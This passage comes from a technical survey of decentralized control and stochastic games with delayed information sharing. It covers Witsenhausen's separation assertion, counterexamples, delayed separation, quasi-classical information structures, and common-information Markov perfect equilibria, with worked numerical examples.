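A law of Witsenhausen's form must prescribe the same action in all three rows. The best pair of laws of this form is $U_2^2 = 2B/7$ and $U_3^1 = 3S/7$, with an expected cost of $3/7 \approx 0.429$, one-seventh more than the optimum. This pair is the best because each law is the best response to the other, the cost is strictly convex in the two actions, and neither action changes what the other controller sees before acting.

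Controller 1 needs to know controller 2's law as well as $B$, because it has to work out $U_2^2$ by applying that law to the value of $B$ that has just become common. In the second row, $A = 1$ and $B = 2$. If controller 2's law subtracted $B$ instead of $B/2$, controller 1 would have seen the same data, but its best action would be 0.5 instead of 1.

The belief $\Theta_3$ is still the same under every strategy, so the example does not contradict Kumar and Varaiya's theorem. But $\Theta_3$ is not sufficient, because the cost depends on $X_3$, which includes $U_2^2$, and neither a belief about $X_2$ nor controller 1's own readings reveal that action.

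Malikopoulos presents the example with every other action fixed at zero, and the counterexample needs this condition. At time 2, controller 1 has seen $A$ and $S$ and can work out $B$. If its otherwise useless action $U_2^1$ were not fixed, it could set $U_2^1 = B$. Its private information at time 3 includes its last action, so it would still know $B$, and a strategy of Witsenhausen's form would achieve the optimal cost.

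### Kurtaran's alternative

In 1979 Kurtaran proposed a belief that includes the missing actions,

$$\Phi_t = \mathbb{P}^g(X_{t-n+1},\, U_{t-n+1:t-1} \mid C_t).$$

In the example, $\Phi_3$ gives controller 1 both $S$ and $U_2^2$, which is all it needs. The belief now depends on the strategy because the recent actions are functions of private data.

Kurtaran proved that this belief suffices at the last time step and cited a dynamic programming argument from a 1976 paper for the earlier steps. Nayyar and colleagues found a gap in that argument, which requires a rule that computes $\Phi_{t+1}$ from $\Phi_t$ and the newly shared data. With a delay of two steps, $\Phi_{t+1}$ includes the actions at time $t$, and the laws that produced them take the entire common record $C_t$ as an input. The update therefore requires $C_t$ itself, which $\Phi_t$ was supposed to replace. Assuming that the laws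 use $C_t$ only through $\Phi_t$ would remove this requirement, but the proof has to establish that property.

Nayyar and colleagues could neither repair the proof nor find a counterexample, so in 2011 they left open whether Kurtaran's result is true. Their results neither imply it nor follow from it.

### Dependence that lasts $n-1$ steps

The 2011 paper gives two replacements for Witsenhausen's assertion. The first is the coordinator's belief about the current state and all private information, which Nayyar and colleagues later rederived as a special case of partial history sharing. In the example, this belief includes $U_2^2$ because that action is part of controller 2's private information at time 3.

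The second result keeps Witsenhausen's belief $\Theta_t$ and adds what remains of the controllers' earlier prescriptions once the shared readings are filled in. Suppose the delay is two steps, and controller 2's prescription at time $t-1$ was to act only if its readings at times $t-2$ and $t-1$ were both 1. By time $t$ the earlier reading has been shared with everyone. If it was 1, the remaining prescription is "act if the reading at time $t-1$ was 1", and if it was 0, the remaining prescription is "do not act". Everyone can work out this remainder, although only controller 2 knows the later reading.

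In general, let $r_t^i$ be the list of controller $i$'s prescriptions from times $t-n+1$ to $t-1$, with all the data that have since become common filled in. Nayyar and colleagues prove that there is an optimal strategy of the form

$$U_t^i = g_t^i(P_t^i,\, \Theta_t,\, r_t^1, r_t^2)$$

for two controllers, and similarly for more. The proof reconstructs the coordinator's belief from these quantities. Starting from $\Theta_t$, the sensor probabilities give the distribution of the first readings that are still private. The remainders in $r_t^1$ and $r_t^2$ turn those readings into actions, and the dynamics give the next state. Repeating these steps up to time $t$ yields the joint distribution of the current state and all the private information.

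The lists are also easy to update. When new data become common, the controllers substitute them into the prescriptions, drop the oldest prescription and add the latest one. At time 3 in the Varaiya–Walrand example, all inputs to controller 2's prescription from time 2 are known, because $B$ is common and the other reading is always zero, so the prescription reduces to the number $U_2^2$.

Nayyar and colleagues call this property delayed separation. A law used at time $t$ affects the information state for the next $n-1$ steps. At time $t+n$ its inputs and the resulting action are all in the shared record, so nobody needs the law to infer anything. With a delay of three steps, for instance, the law used at time 5 affects the information state at times 6 and 7, but not from time 8 onwards. When $n = 1$ the lists are empty, and the result reduces to Witsenhausen's assertion.

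The lists grow quickly with the delay. With two controllers and binary readings and actions, a delay of two steps means each controller's list contains one function of a single bit, so there are four possibilities per controller and 16 in all. With a delay of three, each list contains a function of one bit and a function of three bits, which makes $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ possibilities per controller and over a million for the pair. The dynamic program has to find the best prescriptions for every pairing of one of these combinations with a belief $\Theta_t$ that can arise.

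The problem is simpler when the system consists of coupled subsystems and each controller observes the state of its own subsystem exactly. The common information then includes the full state $X_{t-n}$ and the actions $U_{t-n}$, which together determine $\Theta_t$. Nayyar replaces the belief with this state and these actions, so if there are finitely many states and actions, the dynamic program covers finitely many cases instead of a continuous space of beliefs. Aicardi and colleagues obtained a similar result in 1987.

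### Attempts to recover a program over actions

Both 2011 results lead to dynamic programs that optimize over prescriptions. Several later papers are attempts to recover the classical form, in which the program optimizes over actions and the belief does not depend on the strategy.

Malikopoulos uses a fictitious manager for this purpose in the 2021 paper on team problems. The manager conditions its belief on all the controllers' data, so the belief is strategy-independent by the classical theorem, and the manager can optimise over actions. The paper states that each controller, using only its own data, arrives at the same solution as the manager.

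The Varaiya–Walrand example contradicts this. A manager with everyone's data would know $S$ at time 2 and could achieve zero cost by setting $U_2^2 = S$ and $U_3^1 = 0$, whereas the real team's cost is at least 0.375. Malikopoulos obtains the correct laws for this example, but the calculation bases each action only on the data of the controller that takes it.

A more recent approach gives each controller its own belief and its own dynamic program. Charalambous and Stavrou, in *Simplified Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs with Delayed Sharing Information Patterns*, combine it with a change of measure. They calculate with an artificial probability distribution, called the reference measure, under which the readings are pure noise, independent of the state and of each other. To recover the true expected costs, they weight each outcome by the likelihood ratio

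$$L_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \prod_i \frac{\mathbb{P}(Y_s^i \mid X_s)}{\phi_s^i(Y_s^i)},$$

where $\phi_s^i$ is the distribution of controller $i$'s reading under the reference measure. (Their model also lets the previous actions affect the readings directly.) The true expectation of a cost $c_t$ is then the reference expectation of $L_t c_t$.

The machine with the unreliable sensor shows how this works for one controller. Under the reference measure, each reading is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, whatever the machine's condition. The true probability of a correct reading is 0.8, so a correct reading has weight $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$ and a wrong one has weight $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. After a first reading of 1, the weighted probabilities are $0.5 \times 1.6 = 0.8$ for a faulty machine and $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ for a working one. If the controller continues, they become 0.74 and 0.26, and a second reading of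 1 changes them to 1.184 and 0.104.

These two numbers form an unnormalised belief, since they add up to 1.288 instead of 1. Dividing the first by the total gives 0.919, the same fault probability as before. If the controller always continues, two readings of 1 have probability 0.322 in reality and 0.25 under the reference measure, and the total is the ratio of these two probabilities.

If $q_t(x)$ is the unnormalised belief, its update is

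$$q_{t+1}(x') = \frac{\mathbb{P}(y_{t+1} \mid x')}{\phi_{t+1}(y_{t+1})} \sum_x \mathbb{P}(x' \mid x, u_t)\, q_t(x).$$

This is linear in $q_t$, whereas the ordinary filter also divides by a sum that depends on the old belief. Under the reference measure, the distribution of the next reading does not depend on the state or the actions, which simplifies the expectations in the dynamic program.

In a team, Charalambous and Stavrou give controller $i$ an unnormalised belief about the state and the other controllers' private information, conditioned on everything controller $i$ knows. Let $g^{-i}$ denote the other controllers' laws. With these fixed at their optimal choices, controller $i$ solves a dynamic program of the form

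$$V_t^i(i_t) = \min_{u^i} \mathbb{E}^{g^{-i}}\big[c_t(X_t, u^i, U_t^{-i}) + V_{t+1}^i(I_{t+1}^i) \mid I_t^i = i_t,\, u^i\big],$$

where $U_t^{-i}$ stands for the other controllers' actions. (The formula uses ordinary expectations; the version under the reference measure includes the weights.) The minimisation is over actions, and the belief does not depend on controller $i$'s own strategy.

The belief is independent of the controller's own strategy because it is conditioned on all of the controller's own data, as in Tavafoghi and colleagues' result for a controller with perfect recall. Charalambous, Guvercin and Djouadi (2026), in *Private and Common Information States in Decentralized Parallel Dynamic Programming*, derive programs of the same kind with ordinary probabilities, so the change of measure simplifies the calculations but isn't needed for this independence.

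### What person-by-person optimality leaves out

Charalambous and colleagues write that their method settles the problem open since Witsenhausen's paper. The method recovers the two classical properties only in a limited sense, because both the belief and the program still depend on the other controllers' laws, $g^{-i}$. In the Varaiya–Walrand example, controller 1's belief about $U_2^2$ still depends on whether controller 2's law subtracts $B/2$ or $B$.

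Each program therefore contains the solutions of the others, so they cannot be solved separately. In the example, controller 1's best response to a law $g(B)$ is $(S - g(B))/2$, and controller 2's best response to a law $h(A,B)$ is $\mathbb{E}[S - h(A,B) \mid B]$. Both equations must hold at once. One way to solve them is to start with $g = 0$ and alternate the best responses. Controller 2's law is then $0.25B$ after one round, $0.375B$ after two and $0.4375B$ after three, and it converges to the optimal $0.5B$.

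A solution of the coupled programs is person-by-person optimal, meaning that no controller can lower the expected cost by changing only its own strategy. Charalambous and colleagues compare this with a Nash equilibrium in which all the players have the same cost. Every optimal team strategy is person-by-person optimal, but, as Malikopoulos also notes, the converse is false in general.

For instance, in the private-bit team where playing 0 costs 0.4, "always play 1" and "always guess 1" would satisfy both agents' programs, even though this pair of strategies has a cost of 0.5 and copying the bit has a cost of 0.2.

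In the Varaiya–Walrand example the two kinds of optimality coincide, because the cost is strictly convex and neither controller's action changes the other's information. But the example does not meet the assumptions of either paper by Charalambous and coauthors. For continuous quantities, both papers require the sensors and the dynamics to have probability densities, but in the example the sensors and the dynamics are exact. The change of measure would fail because no single reference distribution can assign positive probability to every value an exact sensor might report.

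The growing common record also remains a difficulty. In the most general programs of the 2026 paper, a controller's law uses its private belief, its private information and all of $C_t$. To replace $C_t$ with a belief about a past state, Charalambous and colleagues restrict the controllers to laws that use only this belief, and assume that a person-by-person optimal strategy exists among these laws. Witsenhausen asserted that the team can do just as well under such a restriction. The 2026 theorem does not show this, because it imposes the restriction from the start.

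They object in turn that the coordinator's method "fails" when the controllers share no information, because its program is then conditioned on nothing. But for finite problems, the method in that case reduces to Witsenhausen's 1973 method, which finds an optimal team strategy.

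## Information structures in which the common belief is strategy-independent

If the controllers share all their information with a one-step delay, they can compute the common-information belief from the shared data without knowing which control laws they have been following. They generally cannot do this with a two-step delay. Several other information structures also make this belief strategy-independent, and a 2026 theorem explains most of them with one condition on who knows what.

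The strong property, independence given the common information alone, is Assumption 2 in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*. As in the partial-history-sharing model, the common information never shrinks, and fixed rules determine which data become common and which stay private. The coordinator's update $F(\pi_t, \gamma_t, z_{t+1})$ then simplifies to

$$\pi_{t+1} = F_t(\pi_t, z_{t+1}),$$

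so the controllers need only the newly shared data $z_{t+1}$ and can ignore the prescriptions $\gamma_t$.

### Actions published together with their reasons

The simplest case is symmetric information, where the common belief is the belief a single controller with the full record would hold. If all the controllers observe the state itself, they do not need the past actions to compute this belief, because it puts probability 1 on the current state.

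With a one-step delay, the factor that contains the control law cancels, because an action and the readings behind it become public together.

The delay may also be one-way. Suppose controller 2 sees controller 1's readings immediately, controller 1 sees controller 2's readings one step late, and both know all past actions. Only controller 2's latest reading is private. The controllers can compute the common belief without using any control law. They start from the belief given the complete record up to the previous step, propagate it through the dynamics, and update it with controller 1's new reading. The sensor probabilities then give the distribution of controller 2's reading.

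The common belief can remain strategy-independent under longer delays if only controller 1's actions affect the state. Controller 1 publishes its readings and actions at once, while controller 2 publishes its readings $d$ steps late and never publishes its actions. Controller 1 has no private information, so its actions reveal only what is already public. Strategy independence then follows from the one-controller theorem, applied to an enlarged state that includes the previous $d$ states. The result still holds if controller 1 publishes its readings one step late.

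Suppose controller 1 runs the machine with the unreliable sensor. Controller 2 has a better sensor, which is right with probability 0.95. It publishes the sensor's readings two steps late and also orders spare parts, which has no effect on the machine. After the public record "1, continue, 1", the probability of a fault is 0.919, and the probability that controller 2's latest reading is 1 is 0.877. Both numbers are the same under every strategy that can produce the record.

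For the common belief to be strategy-independent, controller 2's orders must stay out of the common information. If they became public before its readings, an order at time 2 would raise the probability of a fault at that time from 0.919 to 0.995 if controller 2 orders parts only after a reading of 1, but would leave it unchanged if controller 2 orders parts at every step.

### Private data that soon lose their relevance

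In another case, the private data a controller uses to choose an action never become public. The state has a global part $X_t^0$, which all controllers observe, and a local part $X_t^i$ for each controller $i$, which only that controller observes. All past actions are public. The next state, including its local parts, depends on the current global state, the actions and fresh noise, but not on the current local states.

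Suppose a town has two shops. The global state is the town's level of demand, and each shop's local state is the number of customers it has today. A shop's price may reveal how many customers it had, but tomorrow's numbers depend only on today's demand, today's prices and chance. Given demand and prices, today's customer numbers therefore provide no further information about tomorrow's. Each shop's private information includes only its current number. The common belief depends on the current and previous global states and the previous actions, whatever control laws the shops use.

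The strong property can fail in the paper's variant where the controllers share only a noisy observation of the global state, although the paper asserts that it holds. Suppose that the global state is a fair bit that never changes, controller 1's first local state equals that bit, and the shared observation is pure noise. After controller 1 plays 1, the common belief should assign the bit probability 1 of being 1 if controller 1's law is to copy its local state, but probability 1/2 if its law is always to play 1. The paper's proof drops the latest actions from the conditioning, which is valid only if they reveal nothing more about the global state. This condition holds if the local states are independent of the global state given the common information.

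### Actions that affect only costs

If no action affects the state, the controllers can share their observations with any delay and the common belief will still be strategy-independent. The paper requires the shared data and the private memories to consist only of observations. The control laws then do not affect the state or anything the controllers know, so the belief cannot depend on them, although the actions still affect the costs.

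Publishing the actions can make the common belief depend on the strategy. Suppose that demand for a product is high or low with equal probability and never changes. At each step, seller 1 runs a survey that is right with probability 0.8, then sets a high or low price. The price becomes public after one step and the survey result after two. If seller 1 sets a high price at time 1, the common belief at time 2 that demand is high should be 0.8 if seller 1 follows its latest survey, but 0.5 if it always sets a high price.

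At time 3 the first survey is public, so the belief no longer depends on the law from time 1, but it still depends on the law from time 2. When the first survey indicated high demand and the price at time 2 was high, the belief is 0.941 if seller 1 followed its second survey and 0.8 if it would have set a high price anyway. If the surveys became public after one step, as the prices do, the belief would be strategy-independent. In the private-bit example, the private observation never becomes public, so the belief always depends on the law.

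Keeping the price in seller 1's own memory would also violate the strong property, even if nobody else saw it. The common belief covers private information, so it would include the probability that the stored price is high. That probability is 1 if the seller always sets a high price and 1/2 if it follows its survey.

The paper's final case has a similar gap. The state has a controlled part and an independent uncontrolled part. All observations of the controlled part are public, as are all past actions, but the controllers may have private information about the uncontrolled part. If past actions depend on private information that is still unshared, they reveal something about the uncontrolled part, and the common belief again depends on the control law.

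### Quasi-classical structures

Liu and colleagues replace the list of cases with a general condition. They use Witsenhausen's intrinsic model, which treats each controller at each time as a separate agent that acts once. One decision influences a later one if it can change the information available for the later decision, directly or through a chain of other effects.

An information structure is quasi-classical if, whenever one decision influences another, the later decision-maker knows all the information on which the earlier decision was based. In linear systems, such a structure is usually called "partially nested". The structure is strictly quasi-classical if the later decision-maker also knows the earlier decision.

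A single controller that remembers its readings but forgets its actions has an information structure that is quasi-classical but not strictly quasi-classical. The table classifies several arrangements with two controllers. Except in the rows with an uncontrolled state, both controllers' actions are assumed to affect the state, and both controllers' sensors are assumed to respond to it.

| What the controllers share | Structure | Is the common belief strategy-independent? |
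|---|---|---|
| Observations and actions after one step | Strictly quasi-classical | Yes |
| Observations after one step, actions never | Quasi-classical | Not in general |
| Observations and actions after two steps | Not quasi-classical | Not in general |
| Uncontrolled state, observations after any delay, no actions | Strictly quasi-classical | Yes |
| Uncontrolled state, observations after two steps, actions after one | Not quasi-classical | Not in general |
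| Global state and actions, but no local states | Not quasi-classical | Yes |

In the fourth row, no decision influences any other, so the condition holds automatically. The last row shows that the common belief can be strategy-independent even when the information structure is not quasi-classical.

### The theorem and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove that a strictly quasi-classical team problem has strategy-independent common beliefs if it meets four further conditions:

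1. Each controller observes its current reading and never loses information it once had. It need not record its own actions.
2. If one controller can work out another's past observation or action, that observation or action is common information.
3. If an action does not affect the next state, nobody records it, including the controller that took it.
4. For each controller, any two different distributions of the state would produce different distributions of the other controllers' readings.

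The third condition excludes the stored price. The fourth requires any action that can change the state to also affect what some other controller observes. Without it, the theorem would fail in cases like the private-bit example in which agent 2 observes nothing and the next state equals agent 1's action. That structure is strictly quasi-classical because agent 1's action does not influence agent 2, but the belief about the next state still depends on agent 1's law.

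The proof changes one control law at a time. For controller $i$'s law at time $s$ and the common belief at a later time $t$, there are two cases.

If another controller knows, at time $t$, both the action $U_s^i$ and the information $I_s^i$ used to choose it, then both are common information by the second condition. The belief is therefore conditioned on the control law's input and output, so the law has no further effect on it.

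Now suppose no other controller knows both. Since the structure is strictly quasi-classical, the action cannot have influenced any other controller's information at time $t$. It cannot have affected the state either, because some other controller's next reading would then have changed (fourth condition), and that controller would still remember the reading (first condition). By the third condition, nobody recorded the action. The action therefore affected neither the state nor anyone's information, so changing the law does not change the belief.

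To compare two arbitrary strategies, we replace the laws of the first with those of the second, one at a time. Every intermediate strategy can still produce the same common data, because each replaced law either gives the same recorded action for the same recorded information or has no effect on the data.

The four conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. For example, under one-step delayed sharing, strategy independence holds for any sensors, including ones that violate the fourth condition. The theorem is useful because it applies to structures that nobody has analysed individually.

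### Adding actions to the common information

If a structure is quasi-classical but not strictly quasi-classical, some actions are missing from the record, so the common belief can depend on the strategy. This happened when the machine's controller forgot its action.

Liu and colleagues repair such structures by enlarging the common information. If an action affected the state, they add it as soon as the information used to choose it is common. The enlarged problem is strictly quasi-classical, so under the same conditions its common belief is strategy-independent.

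The enlargement does not change the optimal value. More information cannot make the team worse off, so the enlarged problem's optimal value is at least as good as the original's. Conversely, the team can carry out any deterministic strategy for the enlarged problem without the extra data. All controllers know the control laws and the information used to choose each missing action, so they can compute the missing actions themselves. They compute them in order of time because a later action may depend on an earlier missing one.

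For example, suppose that two controllers share their observations one step late but never share their actions. If they also shared their actions one step late, this would be ordinary one-step delayed sharing, which the team can solve with a strategy-independent belief. The controllers can follow that solution without sharing actions, because each can work out the other's past actions.

The argument relies on everyone following the agreed laws, since if one controller deviates, the others' reconstruction is wrong. It also fails with a two-step delay, because the controllers lack the data needed to compute recent actions. Giving them those data would change the problem, as in the Varaiya–Walrand example, where a fully informed manager had a lower optimal cost.

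Liu and colleagues developed this method for teams that also decide what to communicate. Such teams start with a fixed sharing rule and may share more at a cost, but the extra communication can destroy a quasi-classical structure. This can happen when a controller publishes an action that would otherwise have influenced nobody, as with the seller's price. It can also happen when the decision to communicate depends on private data, because silence then carries information too. Liu and colleagues therefore require controllers to decide what to share using only common information. The controllers may still share private data, but the choice to do so is not itself a signal.

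### A converse under perfect recall

Liu and colleagues also prove a converse. If the common belief is strategy-independent and every controller has perfect recall, now including recall of its own actions, then the structure is strictly quasi-classical, apart from events of probability zero.

The main idea is to change a control law in a way that the common data cannot reveal. Suppose the common data are compatible with two different observations by controller 1, and its law prescribes the recorded action for both. Now suppose the law instead prescribes a different action for the first observation. The same common data can still arise from the second observation but no longer from the first, so the belief changes, which contradicts strategy independence.

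This reasoning applies to every earlier decision, whether or not that decision influenced anyone else. If the controllers have perfect recall and always have at least two actions, the common data must therefore reveal each decision's inputs and action by the next step, so the strong property allows a delay of at most one step.

The cases with longer delays avoid this restriction because some controllers do not record their own actions. In a team with deterministic laws, this loses no information, because a controller that still has its observations can recompute its actions. The case with global and local states avoids the restriction because the controllers discard their old local states. This case also shows that the converse is false without some assumption about memory.

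### Linear systems with quadratic costs

In linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, a partially nested structure has a further advantage. Ho and Chu showed in 1972 that the optimal control laws are then linear in each controller's information. *Joint Communication-Control Strategy Optimization with Partially Nested Information Structures* connects this setting to strategy-independent beliefs. Its dynamics and readings are

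$$X_{t+1} = A_t X_t + \sum_i B_t^i U_t^i + W_t, \qquad Y_t^i = E_t^i X_t + V_t^i.$$

The paper uses linear counterparts of the third and fourth conditions. If $B_t^i = 0$, the action $U_t^i$ does not affect the state, and no controller may record it. If $B_t^i \neq 0$, at least one other controller's next reading must depend on the action, so $E_{t+1}^j B_t^i \neq 0$ for some $j \neq i$. This requirement is weaker than the one in the general theorem, because the other controllers need not be able to distinguish every distribution of the state.

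The paper shows that without the restriction on useless actions, the optimal laws can be nonlinear or fail to exist. An optimum can fail to exist if a controller publishes an action that is useful only as a signal. Suppose the controller sets this action to $\varepsilon Y$, where $Y$ is its private reading, and incurs a cost of $\varepsilon^2 Y^2$. Anyone who knows $\varepsilon$ can recover $Y$ exactly, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The controller can always reduce the cost by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ the signal disappears.

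If the team fixes in advance what it will communicate, the paper's dynamic program yields the optimal control laws in closed form, as a set of Riccati equations. A Riccati equation is a backward recursion for the coefficients of a quadratic value function. In the earlier one-dimensional example with one controller, where each step costs $U_t^2 + X_{t+1}^2$, the lowest expected cost is $s_t m_t^2$ plus a constant, and

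$$s_t = \frac{1 + s_{t+1}}{2 + s_{t+1}}, \qquad s_{T+1} = 0.$$

This gives $s_T = 1/2$, $s_{T-1} = 3/5$ and so on. With several controllers, the laws also need coefficients for the private information. Suppose two controllers share everything one step late and have one decision left, with cost $(X+U^1+U^2)^2 + (U^1)^2 + (U^2)^2$. Their common data give the state a mean of $m$ and a variance of 1, and each has a private reading $Y^i$ whose independent noise has variance 1. The optimal laws are

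$$U^i = -\tfrac13 m - \tfrac15 (Y^i - m).$$

The coefficient of $m$ is the one the controllers would use if they both saw the state. The coefficient of the private term depends on the uncertainty, and would be $-3/11$ if the state's variance were 3 instead of 1.

Earlier work with the common-information approach showed how to find the common part of such laws when the private part is fixed. The 2026 paper optimises both parts. Strategy independence helps because the coefficients chosen at one step do not affect later covariances of the common belief, so the team can calculate the coefficients backwards from the last decision.

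## Games in which the common belief is strategy-independent

A coordinator can solve a team's problem because every controller follows the coordinator's prescription. In a game, each player has its own cost and may secretly deviate to lower it. If the common belief depends on the players' strategies, a secret deviation causes the other player to update the belief with the wrong prescription and arrive at a false one. When the common belief is strategy-independent, both players can compute it from public data, and it remains correct after a deviation. In *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues (2014) describe common information of this kind as rich enough to prevent the players from deceiving each other.

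A pair of strategies $(g^1, g^2)$ is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower its expected cost by changing only its own strategy:

$$J^1(g^1, g^2) \le J^1(\tilde g^1, g^2), \qquad J^2(g^1, g^2) \le J^2(g^1, \tilde g^2)$$

for all alternatives $\tilde g^1$ and $\tilde g^2$. This definition compares complete strategies. With a strategy-independent common belief, the method in *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* finds such a pair by working backwards one step at a time.

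### Virtual players

The controllers have different costs, so the method replaces the coordinator with one virtual player per controller. Virtual player $i$ sees only the common information $c_t$, chooses controller $i$'s prescription $\gamma_t^i = \chi_t^i(c_t)$ and bears controller $i$'s cost.

As with the coordinator, every strategy for the controllers has a counterpart for the virtual players with the same actions and costs. A controller can gain by deviating exactly when its virtual player can gain by the corresponding deviation, so the Nash equilibria of the two games correspond one to one. This correspondence does not need strategy independence. It is useful because the virtual players have no private information, so their game is one of symmetric information.

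Strategy independence makes the common belief $\pi_t$ a suitable state for this game. The next belief is $F_t(\pi_t, z_{t+1})$, and the distribution of the new public data $z_{t+1}$ depends on the past only through $\pi_t$ and the current prescriptions. If virtual player 1 chooses its prescriptions from $\pi_t$ alone, virtual player 2 faces an ordinary Markov decision process with state $\pi_t$, so it can do as well using $\pi_t$ as using the whole public record.

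A Markov perfect equilibrium of the virtual players' game is a pair of strategies that use only $\pi_t$ and form a Nash equilibrium from every time and every public record onwards. This includes records that arise only after a deviation. The corresponding strategies for the controllers have the form

$$U_t^i = g_t^i(P_t^i, \pi_t),$$

and the paper calls them a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium. Since the belief after a given record is the same under all strategies that can produce it, the definition needs no extra rule for what players should conclude from an unexpected action.

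### One-stage Bayesian games

The algorithm starts at the last step and solves a separate Bayesian game for each possible belief $\pi$. In each game, the state and the private information are drawn from $\pi$, each player sees its own private information, and both act once. At earlier steps, player $i$'s cost also includes its expected equilibrium cost from the next step onwards, $V_{t+1}^i$.

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of this game, each player's action is the best one for each value of its private information, given the other player's prescription. If $j$ is the other player, $\gamma^i(p^i)$ must minimise

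$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[c^i(X_t, u, \gamma^j(P_t^j)) + V_{t+1}^i(F_t(\pi, Z_{t+1})) \,\big|\, P_t^i = p^i\big]$$

over the actions $u$. The value functions of the two players can differ, so the algorithm stores one for each player and belief.

Player $i$'s plan for other values of its private information does not appear in this expression, because the current cost depends on the action the player actually takes and the players update the belief without using its prescription. Player $i$ can therefore choose the best action for each value separately. If its private information consists of ten binary readings and it has two actions, it makes 1,024 binary choices instead of comparing $2^{1024}$ prescriptions.

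If the belief depended on the prescriptions, the second term would be $V_{t+1}^i(F_t(\pi, \gamma^i, \gamma^j, Z_{t+1}))$, which contains the whole function $\gamma^i$. For example, in the private-bit team, agent 1's best action for $X = 1$ depended on what it would have done for $X = 0$. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) accordingly describes strategy-independent beliefs as eliminating the incentive to signal.

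### A two-stage game

The paper illustrates the algorithm with a game in which the state and each player's action are either 0 or 1. The initial state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Player 1 sees the state, and player 2 sees a reading of it that is wrong with probability 1/3. One step later, both players learn the state, the reading and both actions.

At each of the two stages, player 2 loses 1 if the actions differ. In state 0, player 1 loses 1 if both players choose 0. In state 1, player 1 loses 1 if player 2 chooses 1, regardless of player 1's action. If the actions differ, the next state is 1 with probability 3/5. If they match, this probability is 3/4 from state 0 and 1/2 from state 1.

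The common belief at the second stage depends only on the previous state and whether the actions agreed, both of which are public by then. Under this belief, the probability of state 1 is 1/2, 3/5 or 3/4.

At the second stage, both players always choosing 1 is an equilibrium. Player 2 then matches player 1, so its cost is zero. Player 1's cost is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, and choosing 0 instead would not change it in either state. Player 1's expected cost is therefore the probability of state 1.

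In the first-stage equilibrium, player 1 chooses the opposite of the state and player 2 chooses the opposite of its reading. Given player 2's rule, player 1's expected costs are as follows.

| State | Player 1's action | Cost at stage 1 | Expected cost at stage 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.650 | 0.983 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.867 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.900 |

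In state 0, player 2 chooses 1 with probability 2/3. If player 1 also chooses 1, it avoids any immediate cost but makes the costly state 1 slightly more likely at the next stage. The immediate saving is larger than the expected increase in later cost. In state 1, player 1's action does not affect its immediate cost, so only the next stage matters. Player 2 will probably choose 0, and state 1 becomes less likely if player 1 does the same.

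Player 2 has no cost at the second stage, so it only tries to match player 1 at the first. Its reading is right with probability 2/3, so choosing the opposite of the reading fails with probability 1/3.

Player 1's total expected cost is the average of 0.7 and 0.867, which is 47/60, and player 2's is 1/3. Player 1's cost consists of 1/6 from the first stage and 37/60 from the second. (The paper's printed formula for these costs leaves out the second stage, but its figure of 47/60 includes it.)

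The second stage has other equilibria. If state 1 has probability 1/2 or 3/5, the players can again choose the opposite of the state and of the reading. Player 2's expected cost at that stage is then 1/3 instead of zero, and player 1's falls to a third of what it was. The algorithm has to select one equilibrium for each belief, and the selection affects the costs the players anticipate at the first stage.

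### Existence and computing effort

Some one-stage games have no equilibrium in deterministic strategies. For example, if one player wants the actions to match and the other wants them to differ, one of them will always want to switch. The paper therefore also allows behavioural strategies, in which a player uses its information to choose a probability distribution over its actions. Every finite Bayesian game has an equilibrium in such strategies, so the backward procedure can find one at every stage. Under the paper's assumptions, a finite game with a final time therefore has a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

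In the two-stage game, the algorithm solves one Bayesian game at the first stage and three at the second. Searching directly for a deterministic equilibrium would take much more work, because each player has $2^{34}$ strategies, about 17 billion. A player has 4 possible laws at the first stage and $2^{32}$ at the second, where there are 16 possible public records and 2 possible private observations.

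In general, the algorithm needs at most one Bayesian game for each public record, and fewer if many records lead to the same belief. The number of games therefore grows at most exponentially with time, whereas the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially. A third stage of the binary game would add only three Bayesian games but raise the number of strategies per player to $2^{546}$.

### Linear-Gaussian games

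Gaussian beliefs form a continuous space, so the algorithm cannot solve a separate game for each one. Gupta and colleagues show that it does not have to if the system is linear and the costs are quadratic. The common belief about the state and the private information is then Gaussian, and its covariance does not depend on the data or the strategies, so the players can calculate it in advance. The mean alone is the state of the virtual players' game.

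At each step, a player's best action is an affine function of the state and the other player's action, as the player expects them to be. If both players use laws of this form, their expected future costs are quadratic in the mean, so the previous step has the same structure. The players can find the equilibrium laws for every value of the mean at once by solving a set of linear equations.

The equilibrium is unique if the players do not react too strongly to each other. When each player's action is a single number, let $r_1$ be the change in player 1's best action when it expects player 2's action to rise by one, and define $r_2$ similarly. The condition is then $|r_1 r_2| < 1$ at every step, taking future costs into account. Otherwise, an equilibrium still exists if the linear equations have a unique solution, but Gupta and colleagues do not guarantee that it is the only one.

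They work through a two-stage game in which player 1 acts only at the first stage and player 2 acts at both:

$$X_2 = X_1 + U_1^1 + U_1^2 + W_1, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + U_2^2 + W_2.$$

Both players want $X_3$ to be close to zero. Player 1 minimizes $X_3^2 + (U_1^1)^2$, and player 2 minimizes $X_3^2 + (U_1^2)^2 + (U_2^2)^2$. Each player $i$ has a private reading $Y_1^i$ of the initial state, and player 2 also has a reading of $X_2$. The players share their first readings and actions one step later. The initial state and all the noises have mean 0 and variance 1.

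At the second stage, player 2 removes half of its estimate of $X_2$. If $m$ is the mean of $X_2$ given the common information, the expected costs from then on are $m^2/4$ for player 1 and $m^2/2$ for player 2, plus constants. At the first stage, let the players' laws be $U_1^1 = aY_1^1$ and $U_1^2 = bY_1^2$. Each law is a best response to the other if

$$a = -\frac{1+b}{10}, \qquad b = -\frac{1+a}{6},$$

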